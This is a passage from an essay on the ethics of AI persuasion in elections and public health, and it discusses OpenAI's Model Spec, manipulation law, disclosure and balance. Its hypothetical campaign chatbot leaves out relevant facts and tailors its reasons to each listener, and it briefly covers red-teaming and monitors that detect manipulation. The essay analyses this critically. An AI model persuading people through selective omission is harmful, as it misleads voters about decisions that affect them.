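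ERR's *LSE uuring* gives the example of a citizen who uses AI to write to a politician. The letter reflects both her own thoughts and the system's training data and design, and she may not be able to tell which parts came from where. Pro says that if citizens can no longer tell their own thinking from the system's influence, this changes what it means for institutions to represent the will of the people.

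This test is too strict if taken literally. Hardly anyone could trace all their political opinions to their sources, and Frank would struggle to separate his own thoughts about the charge from those he read in the motoring club's newsletter. Mill suggests a better test: whether she can explain the opinion and defend it when someone disagrees. An argument in the letter that she had never thought of becomes hers, in the sense that matters, once she understands and accepts it. If she could not answer a question about the letter's second paragraph, she has sent the politician someone else's opinion under her own name.

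The politician has a problem even if every letter passes this test. Suppose she receives 300 thoughtful letters, all worded differently, and 250 of the writers argue that the charge is unfair to people who work at night. She may conclude that 250 residents thought of this independently. If they all asked the same assistant for the best objection to the charge, she is making a mistake that Enríquez and colleagues call correlation neglect, which means treating sources that share an origin as if they were independent. The letters show that the residents accept the objection, but together they are hardly better evidence that it is correct than a single letter. She could ask some of the writers what happens on their own street when the night shift ends, which the assistant would not have known.

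## What restraint would require and what it would cost

The yes campaign could have restrained its chatbot by having it wait until someone asked for arguments, present the no campaign's case as well, say whom it was working for, write more slowly, or explain the driving charge without recommending a vote. Each of these limits would address some of the complaints against the campaign but not others. They would also leave some voters worse off than if they had heard the full case.

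### Rules against manipulation

A ban on manipulation would hardly restrain the campaign. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a ban that European Union institutions were considering in 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law. It covered an AI system only if all of the following were true:

- the system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- it aimed to distort people's behaviour materially, or had that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
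- it thereby caused someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

If the chatbot gave the voter sound reasons and a full answer about her brother, only the third condition applies. The answer that left out his permit was arguably deceptive and left her less able to decide, but even that might have escaped the ban, because someone would still have had to show that four months without an exemption was significant harm. Only the enacted text is binding, but the draft shows how a law against manipulation can allow rational persuasion and some deception that philosophers consider wrong.

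El-Sayed and colleagues' own proposals are also mostly about manipulation. They complain that existing safeguards concentrate on the harmful outcomes of persuasion and neglect harm in the process, such as exploiting a bias. They suggest that developers:

- evaluate models for manipulation and monitor them in use, including by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave;
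- write instructions that steer a model away from manipulative text;
- use language models to detect manipulation, either by instructing an existing model or by training one for the purpose;
- improve training with human feedback, and develop ways to supervise more output than people can read;
- study what happens inside a model when it produces such text.

They leave the question of how to apply these ideas to later work. They favour precaution because people review few of the conversations AI systems have, and because a system can adjust its approach with each reply or influence someone in small steps over a long period.

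A detector that reads one conversation at a time would probably pass the chatbot's answer about the exemption, since every sentence in it was true. If the detector also had the campaign's briefing notes, it could flag answers that left out relevant facts. A monitor that compared conversations could detect that the chatbot told bus passengers about the buses but told drivers about the road repairs. Both additions would be useful, but neither would stop a campaign from presenting a complete and accurate case to someone who did not want to hear it, or from presenting it to ten million willing listeners.

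### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers more than manipulation. OpenAI organised the current version, which it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI admits, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so the document is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what ChatGPT does.

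The strictest commitments are a short list of "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), where the company promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found these principles unchanged. They plainly forbid a million manipulative conversations, but it is harder to say whether a million honest ones could undermine autonomy. Someone who shares Pettit's worries about power would think they could if one owner controlled them all, but someone who thinks that sound reasons support autonomy would disagree.

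Most of the other rules are defaults. The 2025 version gives OpenAI's fixed rules the most authority, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. Either a developer or a user can override a user-level default with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" as one of these defaults in an earlier version. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that objectivity is still the default, but that developers and users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The yes campaign could therefore build its chatbot on an OpenAI model and instruct it to argue for the charge.

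The campaign could not pass the chatbot off as impartial, at least under the earlier version of the Model Spec that Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes. Developers could give a model a specialised role, but could not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. This rule covers a general-purpose assistant whose deployer has secretly told it to favour the charge. OpenAI could restrict or revoke the access of those who broke its policies.

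Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes a "constitution" for its models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. A campaign can follow the letter of a rule against feigned neutrality and still mislead people. Good character might prevent this, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

### Arguing only when asked

In the first version of its Model Spec, OpenAI listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. Taken strictly, this rule would stop an assistant from making the case for the charge even to a voter who had asked to be convinced. A more sensible rule would let AI systems argue only on request. That would spare Claire a dossier she did not want and Bertha a paragraph of reasons in her email, and so meet Davis's objection to persuasion against the listener's will.

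OpenAI now asks for something less strict. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the current version in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this risks paternalism. But OpenAI also tells the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice would better serve her deeper commitments. The model may raise such points "when appropriate", as long as it does not treat a decision it predicts she will make as one she has already made.

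Unlike the angry email, Bertha's is a hard case. The same passage could seem to support interrupting her, since waiting might serve her deeper commitments. Whether the passage does support it depends on the words "when appropriate". Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version applies here, that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and teach neither the model nor the reader what to do in difficult cases. A useful example would explain why an assistant may ask about the angry email but should leave Bertha's alone. One reason is that anger usually passes overnight, while Bertha has already spent three weeks on her decision.

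A rule against unsolicited persuasion would not protect people who ask a question and get a misleading answer. The voter started her conversation with the chatbot, so her complaint about the permit would be just as strong under this rule. The rule also would not reduce the power of a popular assistant, because its owner reaches people through the questions they ask. It would mainly restrain campaigns that text strangers, and most people already ignore those texts.

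### Presenting the other side

Requiring the chatbot to present the opposing case would address the selective use of reasons more directly. It would also help voters meet Mill's demand that they know more than their own side. For example, according to Maginative, an earlier Model Spec required both economic and environmental arguments in response to a question about climate policy.

The effect of adding opposing arguments depends heavily on who chooses them. Suppose the chatbot has raised the voter's confidence in the charge from 50 to 89 per cent with three favourable considerations, as in the earlier calculation, and the campaign must now add three against it. If it chooses weak ones that each lower the odds by a tenth, she ends up at about 85 per cent. If the no campaign had instead chosen three that each cut the odds by two-thirds, she would have ended up at about 23 per cent. A voter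 who knew that the yes campaign had chosen the opposing arguments could allow for this, but one who only counted the arguments on each side would think the list was balanced.

The chatbot could instead show her a statement that the no campaign had written. That would be fairer, and it would let the no campaign reach voters it might otherwise miss. But the no campaign still couldn't answer what the chatbot said in private, and neither side would have a reason to mention the journey records.

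Balance is also a strange thing to ask of an advocate. People don't expect canvassers to carry the other side's leaflets, and they visit a campaign's website to read its case. A duty to be balanced makes more sense for an assistant that people consult as an impartial source. A campaign could have a lighter duty to answer direct questions fully and say where to find its opponents' arguments.

### Saying who is speaking

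Disclosure would let the voter decide how much allowance to make for the chatbot's choice of reasons, and it would be a small burden on the campaign. But an "AI" label would not be enough, because she also needs to know who is paying, what conclusion the chatbot has to defend and whether anyone has told it to leave things out.

The last of these is the hardest to find out. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI notes that users may not see a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer. The company commits to explaining the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, but only encourages developers to do the same. A campaign could publish its instructions voluntarily. If they included "do not mention the permit", a journalist would probably report on the permit within a day, which is a good reason to want the instructions public.

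Klenk suggests that systems could also disclose the assumptions and value-laden considerations that shape their output. Infobae describes an example from the current Model Spec. When someone compares job offers, the model may use a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. The yes campaign's chatbot could likewise tell the voter that it mentioned buses first because she said she travels by bus. She could then ask what it would have told a driver.

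Disclosure corrects a false impression of the speaker, but it does not supply the missing evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gained an advantage even over a judge who knew exactly what the prosecutor was doing. An AI label may also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is correcting mistakes, as in the experiment on health-related conspiracy beliefs, and so leave some people with a false belief they would otherwise have given up. That is a real loss, but hiding that the speaker is an AI would mean misleading people to improve their beliefs, and if they found out, they would have good reason to distrust the next correction.

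### Slowing down and limiting numbers

A speed limit would give the voter more time to consider each claim and check some of them. In the 2026 experiments, it also reduced AI's persuasiveness to the level of coached elite debaters. It would not make the chatbot's claims more accurate or its selection of them fairer, and a voter with a simple question might reasonably prefer a prompt answer.

Slowing the chatbot's text to the pace of a human debater would also do little to limit how many people one actor can persuade. If each conversation lasted 14 minutes, a thousand copies of the chatbot, each holding one conversation at a time, could hold about 34,000 conversations in an eight-hour day. A canvasser working without a break could hold 34.

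The campaign could limit the number of conversations instead. This would bring its reach closer to that of an opponent with less money, as Cohen's principle of equal opportunity seems to favour. But once the chatbot reached its limit, the next voter with a disabled brother would get no answer. Helping the no campaign pay for its own chatbot would improve that campaign's chances without turning any voters away, though somebody would have to decide which groups deserve help, and there may be more than two.

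A limit on each campaign would also not apply to the company whose model all the campaigns use. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". But a limit that a company sets for itself would not satisfy Pettit, because the company could also lift it.

### Declining to take sides

An assistant could give people information about the charge and refuse to recommend a vote. When OpenAI announced an earlier Model Spec, it said its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. If an assistant keeps to this, its owner's opinion of the charge does not spread to everyone who consults it. Residents also have to make the final judgement themselves, and Lazar and Cuéllar think they cannot outsource that judgement.

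Infobae reports a further safeguard in the current version. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what the user seems to want to hear. Frank can ask for the best case against the charge, but if he only mentions that he drives a van, he should get the same assessment as Maya. This would help with the flattery Batista suspects, but only if the models behave this way.

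But an assistant that declines to recommend a vote can still influence one. It might call the charge a tax on drivers or a clean air measure, and it has to choose which effects to mention first. It also has to decide which questions are open. Whether the measure exempts disabled drivers is a matter of fact, and giving "both sides" of it would be useless. How much clean air matters compared with cheap deliveries is a question of values, on which the assistant can reasonably decline to take a side. Whether the charge would reduce pollution falls between the two, because people disagree about it but some of them may be wrong.

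### McKenna's vaccine

McKenna doubts that rules of this kind could settle political disputes about persuasive AI. In his Political Argument, he supposes that everyone agrees on when its use is permissible. The persuader might have to argue for something true, or at least believe it, and use valid arguments with true premises. Listeners might also have to hear a balance of arguments, and the people responsible might need good intentions. Even then, people would have to judge whether a particular chatbot met these conditions, and their judgements would often depend on what they already thought about the issue.

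He imagines a new vaccine against a potentially serious illness. It has passed the required regulatory checks, and ideally more than 95 per cent of people should take it to achieve herd immunity. Public health officials use AI to write messages about its benefits, and perhaps to build chatbots that talk to hesitant people, including parents deciding for their children. Someone who thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks will probably see this as a fair and useful service. Someone who doubts this will be suspicious, and may campaign loudly against it. The doubter can accept all of the conditions and still object, because he thinks the conclusion is false, the officials have left out important evidence, and perhaps their motives are bad.

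McKenna expects each such dispute to increase suspicion of the technology. Persuasive AI would then become another subject of political disagreement instead of helping to resolve it. A small episode at OpenAI suggests how this could happen. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* reports that the company dropped a reference to political neutrality from a policy document. A spokesperson said that the change was meant to "streamline" the text and that other documents still stressed objectivity. The removal of two words made the news because critics on the political right were already accusing OpenAI of pushing a liberal agenda.

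The argument is strongest against conditions that mention truth, balance or good intentions, and weaker against conditions that people can check without agreeing about the vaccine. A supporter and a sceptic can both find out whether the health department put its name on the chatbot and published the chatbot's instructions, and whether outsiders can test it. They can also agree that a quoted trial included 30,000 people while disagreeing about what it shows. Rules on disclosure and access would therefore be easier to apply fairly than a rule that every answer must be balanced.

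Even these rules would not satisfy everyone. A sceptic who thinks officials are corrupt will suspect the published instructions too. But people accept election results they dislike partly because observers from both parties watched the count, and having observers is useful even if some losers never accept the result. McKenna shows that conditions for fair persuasion won't end the argument about vaccines, but they could still serve their purpose, which was to protect listeners whether or not the argument ended.

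### The case against holding back

Someone on the other side of the vaccine dispute could object that this discussion gives far too little weight to illness compared with the ethics of talking. Suppose 93,000 of a city's 100,000 residents have accepted the vaccine. To reach 95 per cent, the health department has to persuade 2,000 of the remaining 7,000. If it may argue only with people who ask, and 1,000 of the 7,000 do, it will miss the target even if it persuades them all. The resulting risk of illness will fall partly on people who cannot take the vaccine and had no say in the department's decision to hold back.

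People who hold a false belief often have no reason to ask whether it is true. The participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments had not asked anyone to change their minds, but they became less confident in their conspiracy theories. A strict rule against unrequested argument would require an assistant to leave such people's beliefs alone. The assistant would also have to give the person with chest pains on hills her marathon plan without a warning, which nobody should want.

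Restraint also gives an advantage to people who don't practise it. If the health department has its chatbot give both sides, write slowly and wait for questions, a seller of fake remedies can do the opposite. Slowing AI down made it less persuasive in the 2026 experiments, so the department would be giving up some of its persuasiveness. Competition between developers adds to the problem. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out in an open market. By the same reasoning, a company that limits how well its models argue may lose campaign clients to one that doesn't.

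The strength of this reply depends on what the limit is for. If a limit protects someone from intrusion, other people's intrusions are no excuse for ignoring it. The fact that a worse adviser is on the way doesn't entitle Alice to press her reasons on Bertha, although it might justify a brief warning. But if a limit protects the balance of public debate, being the only one to follow it can make the balance worse. The department then has a good reason to insist that the remedy seller follow the same rule before the department slows down its own chatbot.

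The third objection is that restraint insults the people it protects. Galley makes this point about David, who said nothing to the waitress because he thought she could not weigh his evidence. A company that withholds good arguments from all its users because it fears they will be convinced seems to think the same of millions of people. Many users also want to be persuaded, as people do when they hire a running coach. El-Sayed and colleagues note widespread demand for persuasion in coaching, weight management and learning new skills, where people willingly submit to it.

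These objections count heavily against silence and against a general rule that AI must not change minds. They are much weaker against disclosure or complete answers, because the health department can comply with both and still make its case. Nor do they justify every method that works. McKenna observes that when a vaccination programme needs public support, it is tempting not to worry much about subtly manipulative means. Klenk holds that benign aims do not make such means acceptable. The department would be doing what Breakey's Anna did to Bob if it left out a rare side effect because the figure might frighten parents.

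Klenk also warns that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their ability to judge for themselves. If so, hearing better arguments now could leave them less able to assess later ones. That risk is a reason for the department's chatbot to explain how a trial works as well as its results, but it hardly justifies keeping those results from parents.

### Silence and balance as influence

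Suppose a company decides that its assistant will not discuss the driving charge during the month before the vote. As before, 200,000 of a million voters would have consulted it. If accurate answers would have switched a net 1% of them from no to yes, the yes campaign has 2,000 fewer supporters because of the silence, and the company has changed the result as surely as if it had published an advertisement.

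The company has not rationally persuaded anyone, since it gave no reasons, and affecting a vote is not always wrong. A printer that breaks down the night before a referendum affects it too. The company's reason for staying silent matters more. If it expected informed voters to support the charge and wanted the charge to fail, it used people's ignorance to get its way. But if it has the same policy for every ballot measure, nobody can say that it picked a side in this one. As with Mills's politician, the test is whether the company would have stayed silent if it had expected silence to help the other side.

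An even-handed policy can still affect some people more than others. Residents with time to read the measure will manage without the assistant, and Frank has the motoring club's newsletter, but the cleaner who starts work at four in the morning may have nothing else to consult. If the company is silent because it fears complaints, it protects itself by leaving her without help.

A balanced answer can mislead even if every statement in it is accurate. If an assistant gives a hesitant parent three reasons for the vaccine and three against, at equal length, she may conclude that experts are about evenly divided when they are not. The petition in van der Linden and colleagues' climate experiment had much the same effect. The assistant could correct this impression by saying how strong the evidence is on each side, but it would then be taking a position on the evidence, as McKenna's sceptic will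 point out.

A company cannot avoid that objection by declining to decide, because its assistant must either tell the parent something or send her away. The assistant would do better to be frank about evidence and more reserved about values. It can tell her what the trials found, how common the side effects were and where researchers still disagree. If she then asks whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, it can explain what people on each side care about and leave the answer to her.
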